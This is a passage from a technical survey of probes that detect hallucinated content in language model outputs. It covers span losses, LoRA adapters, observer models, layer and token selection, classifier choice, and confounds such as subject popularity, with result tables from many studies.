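BCE is the cross-entropy loss for one example. The first sum covers all tokens and weights each by w_i, which is 10 inside a span and 1 elsewhere. The lower weight outside spans limits the effect of errors that the annotator missed. The second sum covers spans and uses only the highest token score in each. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later needs only one high score in each hallucinated span. In a supported span, every token score has to be low because the highest one does.

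Take the library summary again, with made-up scores:

| Span | Token scores | Highest | Decision at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1931" | 0.20 | 0.20 | Supported |
| "a concert hall" | 0.20, 0.85, 0.30 | 0.85 | Unsupported |
| "1988" | 0.35 | 0.35 | Supported |

The unweighted token loss for "a concert hall" is 1.61 + 0.16 + 1.20 = 2.97, mostly from the low scores for "a" and "hall". The span loss is only 0.16, because the high score for "concert" counts for the whole span. All three span decisions are correct. If the detector had averaged the scores instead, "a concert hall" would have received 0.45 and the detector would have missed it.

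The same output looks worse on token metrics. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the flagged tokens with the labeled ones by precision, recall and F1. Here the probe flags one of the three unsupported tokens and no others, so precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. A useful span detector can therefore have a low token F1.

### Adapting the model to the probe

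For their second detector, Obeso and colleagues also train LoRA adapters in the layers below the probe. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller trainable matrices, W′ = W + BA. The adapters change the model's activations, so this detector isn't strictly a probe.

It can also change what the model writes, so the training loss includes a penalty:

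L_total = (1 − λ) L_probe + λ L_penalty

They tried two penalties. The first is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the adapted and original models' next-token probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The table shows the effects on Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's response to the original's, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

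| Detector | KL divergence | Win rate (%) | MMLU (%) | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 50.0 | 70.9 | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9 | 63.4 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, next-token penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4 | 67.4 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8 | 71.2 | 0.890 |

The KL penalty keeps nearly all of the gain in detection without making the model's responses worse. However, most of the paper's experiments used the next-token penalty with λ = 0.01, and that version of the model lost about two thirds of its comparisons. Someone who wanted to use those adapters could generate the text with the original model and then run the adapted copy over it, which requires a second pass.

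### One answer against many samples

Obeso and colleagues trained the detectors for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B on about 25,000 labeled answers, including some from Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. They then compared them with three measures of uncertainty. Entropy and perplexity come from the probabilities of a single answer. For semantic entropy, they cut the answer off just before an entity, sampled ten continuations and measured how much the meanings differed. HealthBench contains medical questions that they did not use for training. The scores are AUROCs:

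| Model and data | Better of entropy and perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, LongFact | 0.760 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| 8B, HealthBench | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| 8B, TriviaQA | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| 70B, LongFact | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| 70B, HealthBench | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| 70B, TriviaQA | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |

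In long answers, both detectors beat the sampling method by a wide margin while using only one answer, whereas sampling did better than probes on Kossen and colleagues' short answers. One likely reason is that a long text can continue truthfully in many ways. After "She studied in", a model might name a city, a decade or a language, so disagreement between samples is a poor sign of error. The probes were also trained on thousands of labeled long answers. Linear probes that Obeso and colleagues trained only on TriviaQA had an AUROC on LongFact about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers.

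The TriviaQA scores look better partly because the test kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. Even so, plain entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA for the 8B model.

Asking the model directly whether it had hallucinated worked badly for long text. When Obeso and colleagues quoted a sentence from the model's answer and asked the model whether that sentence contained a hallucination, the AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.68.

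These scores cover only the entities that the annotator picked out. In practice, nobody marks the entities in advance, so false alarms on ordinary words count too. Taking the highest score in each span also gives longer spans more chances to be flagged, which would inflate the AUROC if hallucinated spans tend to be longer. The same rule applies to entropy and perplexity, so span length probably explains little of the probes' lead over them.

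One experiment monitored every token as Llama-3.3-70B answered SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and made the model decline to answer as soon as any token scored above 0.5. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 55% to 9% and correct ones from 21% to 10%. Obeso and colleagues consider this trade-off impractical.

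A more flexible classifier may help. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used the same kind of annotations with Qwen2.5-7B and reported an AUROC of 0.953 for an MLP probe and 0.902 for a linear one. But their accuracy figures for these probes match the AUROCs to four decimal places, which suggests that at least one set of figures was misreported.

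### The first hallucinated token

The first token of a hallucinated span is easier to detect from output probabilities than the tokens that follow it. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, recomputed these probabilities for RAGTruth responses by three Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B. Entropy and perplexity each distinguished first tokens from non-hallucinated tokens with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but the AUROC for later tokens was barely above 0.5.

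This makes sense for output probabilities, because a model with no good basis for its next detail may spread probability over several words. Once it has written "concert", "hall" is easy to predict. But the first token of a correct name or date can also be hard to predict, and most of the correct tokens in this comparison were not of that kind. Part of the signal may therefore mark the start of any specific detail, true or false.

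Hidden states show the same pattern less sharply. Gupta and Buscaldi probed SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, with an MLP that scored each token separately:

| Tokens to detect | Share of all tokens | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of a hallucinated span | 2.4% | 0.900 | 0.330 | 0.35 |
| Later in the span | 26.6% | 0.716 | 0.460 | 0.49 |

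The probe has a higher AUROC on first tokens than on later ones, but a lower F1 because first tokens are so rare. Guessing would give an area under the precision-recall curve equal to each type's share of tokens. The probe's area is about 14 times that baseline for first tokens and 1.7 times for later ones.

Hallucinated spans in Snel and Oh's data have a median length of six to eight tokens, so if every token in a span gets the training label 1, most positive examples carry a weak signal. A separate "begin" tag avoids this but makes the result depend on where the annotator starts the span. In the library example, the tag would fall on the harmless word "a". Obeso and colleagues' loss avoids both problems because it rewards a high score anywhere in the span, whether on the first word of an invented name or the last digits of "born in 2002".

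A detector can also carry evidence from one token to the next. In RAGTruth, Itkin found that a word is hallucinated with a probability of 0.902 if the previous word was, but only 0.006 if it was not. Itkin's detector computes 33 features for each word, such as whether the word occurs in the source and how unlikely it is under another model. It doesn't use the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. Logistic regression on each word alone had an AUROC of 0.730, an MLP 0.765, and a recurrent network that reads the whole sequence 0.840. Most of this last gain comes from using the neighbouring words. However, the network reads in both directions, so it needs the text after a word and can't flag the word as soon as it is written.

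The benefit is less clear for hidden states. Gupta and Buscaldi added a recurrent network and a layer that rules out impossible sequences of tags, such as "inside" directly after "outside". For SmolLM2, the layer raised precision on first tokens from 0.29 to 0.42 but cut recall from 0.40 to 0.24, and F1 stayed slightly below that of the MLP. The generating model's attention has already brought earlier context into each hidden state, so a sequence model may have less to add.

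### Probing a reader instead of the writer

All the hidden-state probes in this section so far use the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. Researchers can instead probe an observer model, which processes text that another model wrote. They put the source passage and the finished response into one prompt, run the observer once without generating text, and probe its hidden states. This requires an extra forward pass, but the text can come from a closed model such as GPT-4.

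The approach suits faithfulness because all the evidence is in the prompt. An observer model can detect that "concert hall" conflicts with "museum" by comparing two texts, regardless of what the writer model had learned. For factuality, the observer must have learned the facts itself. Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probes still worked on other models' answers, typically with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Larger observers did better, and all observers did better on smaller models' answers, as expected if the observer's knowledge limits detection.

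O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, tested observers on faithfulness, and Rathmayr and colleagues did so a year later. Rathmayr and colleagues write that they know of no earlier probe on a separate reader, but the 2025 study is one. The designs differ in almost every choice:

| | O'Neill and colleagues | Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Observers | Gemma-2, 2B to 27B | Qwen2.5, 3B to 14B, and Llama 3.1 8B |
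| Unsupported text | Written on request by other models | Errors that six models made in ordinary responses |
| What the label covers | The last sentence | The whole response |
| Hidden state | At the final full stop | Average over all response tokens |
| Main result | F1 of 0.97 to 0.99 on news, 0.75 on contradictions | AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 |

For the news data, O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini replace a sentence in an article's summary with either a correct sentence or one containing an invented detail. Their other data set, ContraTales, has short stories whose last sentence contradicts an earlier one. In one story, a man who has been bald for ten years goes for a haircut. Their probe, a logistic regression on the observer model's hidden state, beat the comparison methods by 5 to 27 points of F1. On news, the next best method was Lookback Lens, a classifier that compares each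 head's attention to the source with its attention to the new text. On ContraTales, the probe scored 0.75 with Gemma-2-9B as the observer and 0.84 with the 27B observer. Counting words that do not occur in the story scored 0.66, and Lookback Lens scored 0.48.

The near-perfect scores on news probably overstate how well the probe would work on real summaries. A sentence written to contain a made-up detail may differ in style from one written to be accurate, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could inflate the results.

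To test whether the probe's direction also affects what a model writes, they added it to layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B at the start of each summary, scaled by a factor between −60 and 60, and had GPT-4.1 judge the summaries. With a factor of 60, 86% of the summaries contained hallucinations and fewer than 5% were repetitive. With a factor of −60, only 35% contained hallucinations, but 84% were repetitive. In a million pieces of ordinary text, the passages with the lowest probe scores were also full of repetition, so the direction may partly separate new material from repeated material. Since a model that keeps repeating itself has little opportunity to invent anything, the steering result is weak evidence that the direction represents whether the source supports a claim.

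Rathmayr and colleagues trained their Grounding Probe on natural errors, using 15,090 RAGTruth responses, each labeled 1 if the annotators had marked any part of it as unsupported. The probe averages the observer's hidden states from a middle layer over the response's tokens, leaving out the source and the question. Like Kazei's probe, it then applies standardisation, principal component analysis and logistic regression, but it keeps 512 dimensions instead of 16. Without dimensionality reduction and with the default penalty on the weights, the probe nearly memorised its training data, and its test AUROC was only 0.786 to 0.851.

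The observer's size made little difference, with an AUROC of 0.879 for the 3B observer and 0.894 for the 14B one. When Rathmayr and colleagues instead asked the same observers whether the response contained anything unsupported, AUROC ranged from 0.418 to 0.728. They tried only one wording of the question, so better prompts might narrow the gap.

Pooling responses from the six writer models also raises the headline AUROC. Their rates of unsupported responses range from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B, so a probe can improve its score by detecting which kind of model wrote the text. When AUROC is calculated for each writer and then averaged, the 14B observer's score falls from 0.894 to 0.857. Its score on GPT-4's responses is 0.811. Summaries were the hardest of the three tasks, with AUROCs from 0.770 to 0.838 depending on the observer. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors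 Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of earlier detectors' success on RAGTruth to a spurious correlation in the data.

Because the Grounding Probe averages over the response, it can't show where the error is. Rathmayr and colleagues combined its score with that of LettuceDetect, a text classifier that marks unsupported spans. The combination reached an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.864 for LettuceDetect alone. An observer can locate errors on its own if its probe scores each token. Gupta and Buscaldi report that observers detected the first token of a hallucination at least as well as the writer's own hidden states did, sometimes even when the observer was the smaller model.

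## Choosing the layer, the token and the classifier

Anyone building a probe must decide which layer to take activations from, at which token, and what classifier to fit. The studies so far combined these choices in many ways:

| Study and target | Model | Activation | Layer | Token | Classifier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, conflict | Llama-3-8B | Hidden state | 13–14 of 32 | Last of prompt | Logistic regression | Accuracy 0.90 |
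| Tighidet and colleagues, source | Pythia-1.4B | Attention and MLP activations | 15 | Last of prompt | Linear | Accuracy 0.87 |
| Brink and colleagues, source | Llama-3.1-8B | Hidden state | Learned blend of all | First generated | Logistic regression | Macro-F1 0.92 |
| Azaria and Mitchell, false statements | Llama-2-7B | Hidden state | Best of those tested | Last of supplied statement | Small neural network | Accuracy 0.83 |
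| Snyder and colleagues, wrong answers | Falcon-40B | MLP block | Last | Last of prompt | Small neural network | AUROC 0.82 |
| Aiersilan, false answers | Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit | Hidden state | 13 of 32 | Last of supplied answer | Linear | AUROC 0.91 |
| Obeso and colleagues, invented entities | Llama-3.1-8B | Hidden state | 30 of 32 | Every generated token | Logistic regression | AUROC 0.85 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues, unsupported text | Qwen2.5-14B, as observer | Hidden state | 20th from the end | Average over response | Logistic regression | AUROC 0.89 |

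These scores can't show which combination is best, because the targets, data and metrics differ. Studies that vary only one choice at a time are more informative.

### Why middle layers usually win

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes at every layer of 11 models to separate correct from incorrect answers supplied by TruthfulQA. In the eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the best layer was 46% to 75% of the way through the network, and the probe there had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97.

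Probes do badly on early layers partly because attention has not yet brought enough information to the probed token, as in Zhao and colleagues' conflict curve. The reason scores fall again near the output is less obvious. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the middle layers hold more abstract meaning, while the last layers bring back information about particular words as the model prepares to predict the next token.

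They turned this idea into a rule for choosing a layer without training a probe on each one. The rule uses intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe how a set of vectors varies. They estimate it by dividing each vector's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds μ with probability μ^(−d), so the median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.04 in twenty. Intrinsic dimension usually peaks once in the middle layers and often reaches a higher peak near the output. The rule picks the first peak that isn't overtaken by a steady rise over the next few layers.

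Wang and colleagues report that picking the layer where intrinsic dimension first peaks gives the best layer or one close to it across models and data sets. Six other criteria, including the highest intrinsic dimension overall, did not do so reliably. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the first peak could mark a good layer for some other reason.

Late layers are sometimes best. In the three GPT-2 models that Cho and colleagues tested, all with fewer than a billion parameters, the best layer was the last. A small network may need its full depth to compute what a larger one computes by its middle layers, although the GPT-2 models are also much older. The best layer also depends on the task. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, tested three sizes of Qwen3 on trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions. After the answer, the median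 best layer was 68% of the way through the network for trivia and 89% for the medical questions.

Other papers' use of late layers is weak evidence about which layer is best. Liang and Wang place their probe 95% of the way through the model by default, citing earlier studies. Aiersilan found that the last layer was best for Llama on synthetic facts, but many late layers had an AUROC of about 1.000, so the ranking among them was arbitrary.

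### How picking the best layer inflates a score

If researchers test a probe at every layer and report the highest test score, part of that score is luck. Suppose all 32 layers have a true AUROC of 0.80, and the test set has 40 hallucinations and 40 sound answers. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.05. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would average about 0.90, or 2.07 standard errors above the true value.

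The errors are not independent, because every layer faces the same test items and neighbouring hidden states are very similar. With a correlation of 0.9 between layers, the expected inflation is:

2.07 × 0.05 × √(1 − 0.9) = 0.03

With 2,700 test items, as in RAGTruth, it would be only about 0.006.

*Character Information in Language Models* (2026), a study of what models encode about spelling, compared the best layer's accuracy with that of a layer chosen on other data. The average difference was 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The difference can be much larger in other kinds of models. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on validation data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer's apparent advantage over the output became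 a disadvantage.

Aiersilan's best-layer scores on TruthfulQA may be a few hundredths too high because they come from only about 80 test items. The choice of layer matters less for HaluEval-QA, where Llama's score was about 0.998 across roughly layers 12 to 24.

### Fixing the choice of layer

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on a validation split and use the test data only once. Nested cross-validation does this repeatedly, choosing the layer within each training portion. If the probe will be used on a new data set, the layer can be chosen using only other data sets. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) scores every layer on held-out questions from several other data sets, averages the AUROCs, and fixes the layer with the highest average before using any labels from the new data set.

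A second option is to use all the layers and learn how much weight each should get, as Brink and colleagues did for AttriWiki.

A third is to average several probes. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, call their version LayerMix:

1. Fit a logistic regression at every layer and score it by five-fold cross-validation within the training data.
2. Keep the five best layers, which are usually neighbours.
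3. Retrain a probe on each of the five and average their predicted probabilities.

The table gives the average AUROC for three models and three data sets:

| Layers used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 0.910 |
| Last | 0.918 |
| Middle | 0.941 |
| Average over all layers | 0.944 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
| LayerMix | 0.954 |

LayerMix takes about 35 seconds for 5,000 examples once the hidden states are stored. It outperforms the middle layer by only 0.013, so the middle layer is a reasonable default when there is no labeled data to spare for a comparison.

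Elaborate layer selection may not always help. Gupta and Buscaldi picked several "critical" layers of SmolLM2 by a geometric rule, then replaced them with a random set. F1 on the first tokens of hallucinations stayed the same or improved. For their MLP probe, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.330 to 0.380, but AUROC fell from 0.900 to 0.854, a larger drop than their description, "marginally lower", suggests.

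### What each token position can contain

Because each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, the position sets a hard limit on what a probe can detect:

| Position | Available information | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The question and any passage | Nothing about which answer follows |
| First generated token | The prompt and the first piece of the answer | Little of a long answer |
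| Exact answer tokens | The prompt and the answer itself | Someone must first locate them |
| Last generated token | The whole response | Sensitive to rambling at the end |
| Average over the response | Every part of the response | Short errors get diluted |

A probe on the last prompt token can predict whether a model is likely to fail before it writes anything, but it can't judge a particular answer. If the model samples ten different answers to one question, the hidden state at this position is the same for all ten, so the probe gives them all the same score. The same applies when an observer model reads responses by several writers to one prompt.

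Probing the first generated token instead of the last prompt token sometimes helps. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical hallucinations, this raised the best AUROC from 0.843 to 0.863 for Llama-3.1 and from 0.790 to 0.808 for BioMistral, but hardly changed it for the other two models. Each figure is the best over the layers, so differences this small could partly reflect selection.

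Probing a later token can make detection worse. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), AUROC for Pythia-1.4B fell from 0.663 before generation to 0.580 four tokens later, and for Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 0.630 to 0.601. The token at a fixed position may be "the" in one answer and a name in another. The same study found that measures of output confidence detected errors better than the probe, so the probe's only advantage there was that it worked earlier.

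In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) probed the exact answer tokens, the part of the response that states the answer. In "The guardian of Scotland in 1297 was Robert the Bruce, who later became king", these are the tokens of "Robert the Bruce". According to Wang and colleagues, probes did better there than at the last prompt token or the last generated one. They also note that finding the exact answer tokens requires either the reference answer, which a deployed detector doesn't have, or another language model, which adds computation. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) compared the token just before the exact answer, the last token within it and the last token of the whole response, and its conclusions held for all three.

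The last generated token can draw on the whole response, but models often repeat themselves or drift off the subject near the end. Wang and colleagues therefore use the hidden state at the end of the first sentence, which consistently beat the last token in their tests. This works when the first sentence contains the answer, but in a biography it would miss an invented university in the second paragraph.

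Averaging hidden states over the response, as Rathmayr and colleagues do, avoids having to guess where an error will be. They leave the source passage out of the average because its hidden states are the same whether the response is faithful or not. Averaging also dilutes short errors, since a five-token error in a 200-token response makes up only 2.5% of the average. Some earlier studies also found that averages worked less well than the last token, because the hidden states of early tokens contain no information from later ones.

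### Is the signal just a difference between two averages?

Lee and colleagues also asked how complex the classifier needs to be. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with TruthfulQA, HaluEval's dialogues and FaithDial, a set of dialogues based on supplied text. The design pairs factual answers with hallucinated ones, all of them supplied, and the probe uses the hidden state at the last token.

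The simplest classifier they tested uses only the difference between the two class averages:

δ = μ₁ − μ₀, with score s(x) = δ·x

Here μ₁ is the average hidden state for hallucinated answers and μ₀ the average for factual ones. This score had an average AUROC of 0.834. Fisher's linear discriminant also accounts for how the entries vary together within each class, which the covariance matrix Σ records:

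w = Σ⁻¹δ, with score s(x) = w·x

Suppose, for example, that δ = (1, 0), so only the first entry differs between the classes on average. Within each class, both entries have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The discriminant's weights are then (2.78, −2.22). The second entry has a large weight although its average is the same in both classes, because subtracting it cancels noise that the two entries share. If the entries are normally distributed, AUROC rises from 0.76 with δ as the weights to 0.88 with the discriminant's weights.

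With 4,096 entries, however, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct values, far too many to estimate well from a few thousand examples. Shrinkage moves the estimate towards a simpler matrix in which all entries have the same variance v and no correlation:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − λ)Σ + λvI

Shrinkage discriminant analysis reached 0.920, compared with 0.834 for the mean difference and 0.952 for the best classifier, logistic regression with a strong L2 penalty (on the sum of the squared weights). Shrinkage therefore closed about 73% of the gap between the mean difference and the best classifier. Lee and colleagues conclude that the signal looked complicated but is mostly linear, with a covariance that is hard to estimate.

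| Classifier | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference removed | 0.499 |
| Mean difference only | 0.834 |
| Mean difference and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Shrinkage discriminant | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, strong L2 penalty | 0.952 |

The result in the first row is close to inevitable for a linear classifier, so it is not strong evidence that the mean difference is the whole signal. Deleting δ makes the two class averages equal, and the best logistic regression for classes with equal averages has all its weights at zero. In the small example, deleting the first entry also reduces detection to chance, even though the second entry had raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88. The first-row result also couldn't reveal a nonlinear signal.

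An MLP with 256 hidden units, trained on the same layers, provides better evidence that the signal is linear, because its AUROC never differed from that of the penalised logistic regression by more than 0.002. Aiersilan, also using supplied answers, found differences of no more than 0.01. Cho and colleagues projected the hidden states onto two to eight directions chosen using the labels. In that space, comparing the distances to the two class averages came within 0.02 of a trained probe. Using several averages per class made the results worse, which suggests that each class forms a single cluster.

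Cho and colleagues also kept all answers to a question in the same fold. Lee and colleagues describe no such step, and their 4,135 TruthfulQA items come from far fewer questions, so similar answers could occur in both training and test data. Any leakage probably made little difference, because Cho and colleagues still got 0.92 on Llama-3.1-8B, close to Lee and colleagues' 0.937.

### Twelve alternatives

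Lee and colleagues then compared the penalised logistic regression, which scored 0.952, with twelve more elaborate designs. The best, a small neural network modelled on continuous change through the layers, reached 0.890. Another concatenated the hidden states of three layers (0.870), a third used the changes between neighbouring layers (0.810), and a fourth described how the vector's length changed with depth (0.773). One design has no score to compare because it aligns one data set with another and can't run on a single one.

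These results don't show that logistic regression beats the best published detectors, because the researchers built these designs to test particular ideas about geometry and simplified the one they adapted from earlier work. They did run the official code for CLAP, a published method that applies attention across layers, which reached 0.928.

The strength of the penalty mattered more than many changes in architecture. In tests on instruction-tuned models, making the penalty a thousand times stronger than the common software default raised the score of the best-layer logistic regression from 0.935 to 0.957. A new method can therefore look better than it is when compared with a weakly penalised linear probe.

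### Three cases for richer inputs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, discard the hidden state's content and measure how each layer changes it. Let Δx_i be the change that a layer makes at token i. They project this change onto the hidden state x_j of every token j in the context:

p_ij = Δx_i·x_j / ‖x_j‖

They convert these projections into proportions with softmax and compare the results with the layer's attention weights using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A low score means that the change points towards the tokens receiving attention. They interpret a high score as a sign that the MLP block contributed more, drawing on stored knowledge. They average the scores over tokens to get one number per layer, and a small MLP classifies the resulting list.

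The ICR Probe had the highest AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations of model and data set, by 0.017 to 0.097 over the next best method. In the other two, both on TriviaQA, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier beat it by 0.054 for Qwen2.5 and 0.033 for Llama-3. On three of the four data sets, the probe's performance fell most when the middle layers were removed. The comparison does not include a strongly penalised logistic regression trained on correctness labels, so it doesn't show that the probe's new input is better than a well-fitted simple probe. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the ICR Probe's AUROC was only 0.578, but they ran it on supplied answers, and it was designed for answers the model generates.

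Mrykhin and Malykh instead change the model's input by inserting a few trainable vectors among the token embeddings, usually at the start. They train these vectors together with a linear probe while keeping the model's weights frozen. The vectors act like a learned instruction that makes the model's hidden states more useful to the probe. The final classifier is still linear, so this method doesn't contradict the case for linear classifiers.

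On the models' own answers, the method improved AUROC by 0.027 to 0.113 in eight of nine combinations. The largest gain was on TriviaQA with Qwen3-32B, from 0.755 to 0.868. The linear baseline used the weak default penalty, which might account for some of the smaller gains but probably not for the largest. The method takes much more compute to train, about 85 minutes on one GPU for the 8-billion-parameter model on trivia and 27 hours for the 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The inserted vectors also change the activations, so the probe can't reuse those from ordinary generation.

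Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, add more layers but keep the way of combining them simple. At the last prompt token, they fit a logistic regression to the output of each attention head and keep one head per layer. They then average the layers' scores before the sigmoid:

L̄ = (1/m) Σ L_ℓ

In 18 combinations of six models and three data sets, combining layers with equal weights raised AUROC by 0.006 to 0.052 over a single layer chosen on the training data. Learning the weights with Fisher's discriminant did not improve the average AUROC (0.896, against 0.897 with equal weights). With a sixteenth of the training data, learned weights did worse than equal ones in every case, by up to 0.092, which again shows how hard covariance is to estimate. Hidden states did about as well as attention heads on two data sets and better on the third.

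All 18 combinations used statements supplied in the prompt, so the representation of the last prompt token could contain information from the complete statement. Only the fourth data set, TruthfulQA, tested whether the models' own errors could be predicted before they answered. AUROC there ranged from 0.712 to 0.810. Guo and colleagues' method scored 0.007 to 0.036 higher than a method with learned aggregation for five models and 0.003 lower for the sixth.

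### How far the paired design carries

The claim that simple probes suffice is based on results for supplied answers, where AUROC is about 0.95. The Prompt Embedding Probes improved results on answers the models generated themselves. The linear baseline scored mostly between 0.70 and 0.82 on those answers, which left more room for a better input to raise the score.

Lee and colleagues ran a small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA. On supplied answers, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.943. When they applied the mean difference from those answers to 817 answers the model had written, 370 of them hallucinated, AUROC fell to 0.477. The mean differences for supplied and generated answers had a cosine similarity of −0.095, so the two directions were almost unrelated.

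The pilot shows that a direction fitted to supplied answers may be useless for detecting a model's own errors. A logistic regression trained on generated answers might still work well, so the pilot doesn't show that detecting those errors requires a complex classifier. To settle that, a study would have to compare the richer methods with a strongly penalised logistic regression on the same generated answers, choosing the regression's layer and penalty on validation data.

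## Whether hallucination probes read truth or something correlated with it

The usual argument that a model's hidden states encode truth has two premises:

1. The labels in a data set mark which of the model's answers are correct.
2. A probe trained on hidden states predicts these labels for questions outside its training data.

But these premises establish only that something in the hidden states goes along with the label in this data set. To conclude that it is truth, the argument needs a third premise:

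3. Nothing else in the hidden states tracks the label well enough to explain the probe's score.

Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of questions about famous people and 20% of questions about obscure ones, and the data contain equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only fame can then predict whether an answer is correct with 80% accuracy. Testing on held-out questions won't reveal the problem, because they contain the same correlation. A random-label control, which tests for memorisation, won't reveal it either, because the probe doesn't rely on memorisation.

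A hallucination probe might detect whether the model recalled anything about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. The subject's fame is one example of this broader confound. The probe might also respond to the question itself, the length of the answer or an upcoming refusal.

### Recall without truth

A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with a guess, such as "Portland". If it completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago", it is also wrong, but it has drawn on a strong association from its training data. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) calls the first kind of error an unassociated hallucination and the second an associated one.

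They separated the two as follows:

1. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B completed 12,293 statements about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, taken from Wikidata.
2. A name-matching program, backed up by a model judge, marked each answer as correct or wrong.
3. For each wrong answer, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence.
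4. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated. Otherwise, they counted it as unassociated.

For Llama, this gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then trained separate probes to distinguish correct answers from each kind of error, and compared them with two simple scores. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama:

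| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the name's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Popularity alone detects unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do. On associated errors, popularity and answer probability are no better than guessing, and the best probe reaches an AUROC of only 0.69. For Mistral, the last-token probe scores 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones.

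Cheang and colleagues attribute the gap to how models recall facts. Early layers gather information about the person at the name's position, attention in the middle layers carries it to the last token, and later layers pick out the answer. Correct answers and associated errors both depend on this process, so the two groups' hidden states look alike. When the model has little information about the person, less reaches the last token and the hidden states stay close together. At layer 25, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5 among unassociated errors but only about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors.

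How the errors were sorted also affects the scores. Every associated error depends on the name more than the average correct answer does. Suppose half of the correct answers fall below that average, and the other half depend on the name as strongly as the associated errors do. A detector that measured only this dependence would then have an AUROC of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the 0.69 needn't reflect any signal of truth. The sorting also accounts for some of the 0.93 for unassociated errors. But the last-token probe used the last layer, which is often not the best one, so 0.69 may understate what a probe could achieve.

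Fine-tuning led to a similar result. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse in cases of unassociated error, it refused 82% of new cases of that kind. When they trained it on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new cases. Even with all its layers available for training, the model also had trouble separating associated errors from correct answers.

Associated errors, the kind that probes tend to miss, make up 16% of Llama's errors in this data set, but their share depends on how popular the subject is. For the most popular people, 52% of Llama's answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so almost 30% of its errors were associated. For the least popular people, about 1% of its errors were associated.

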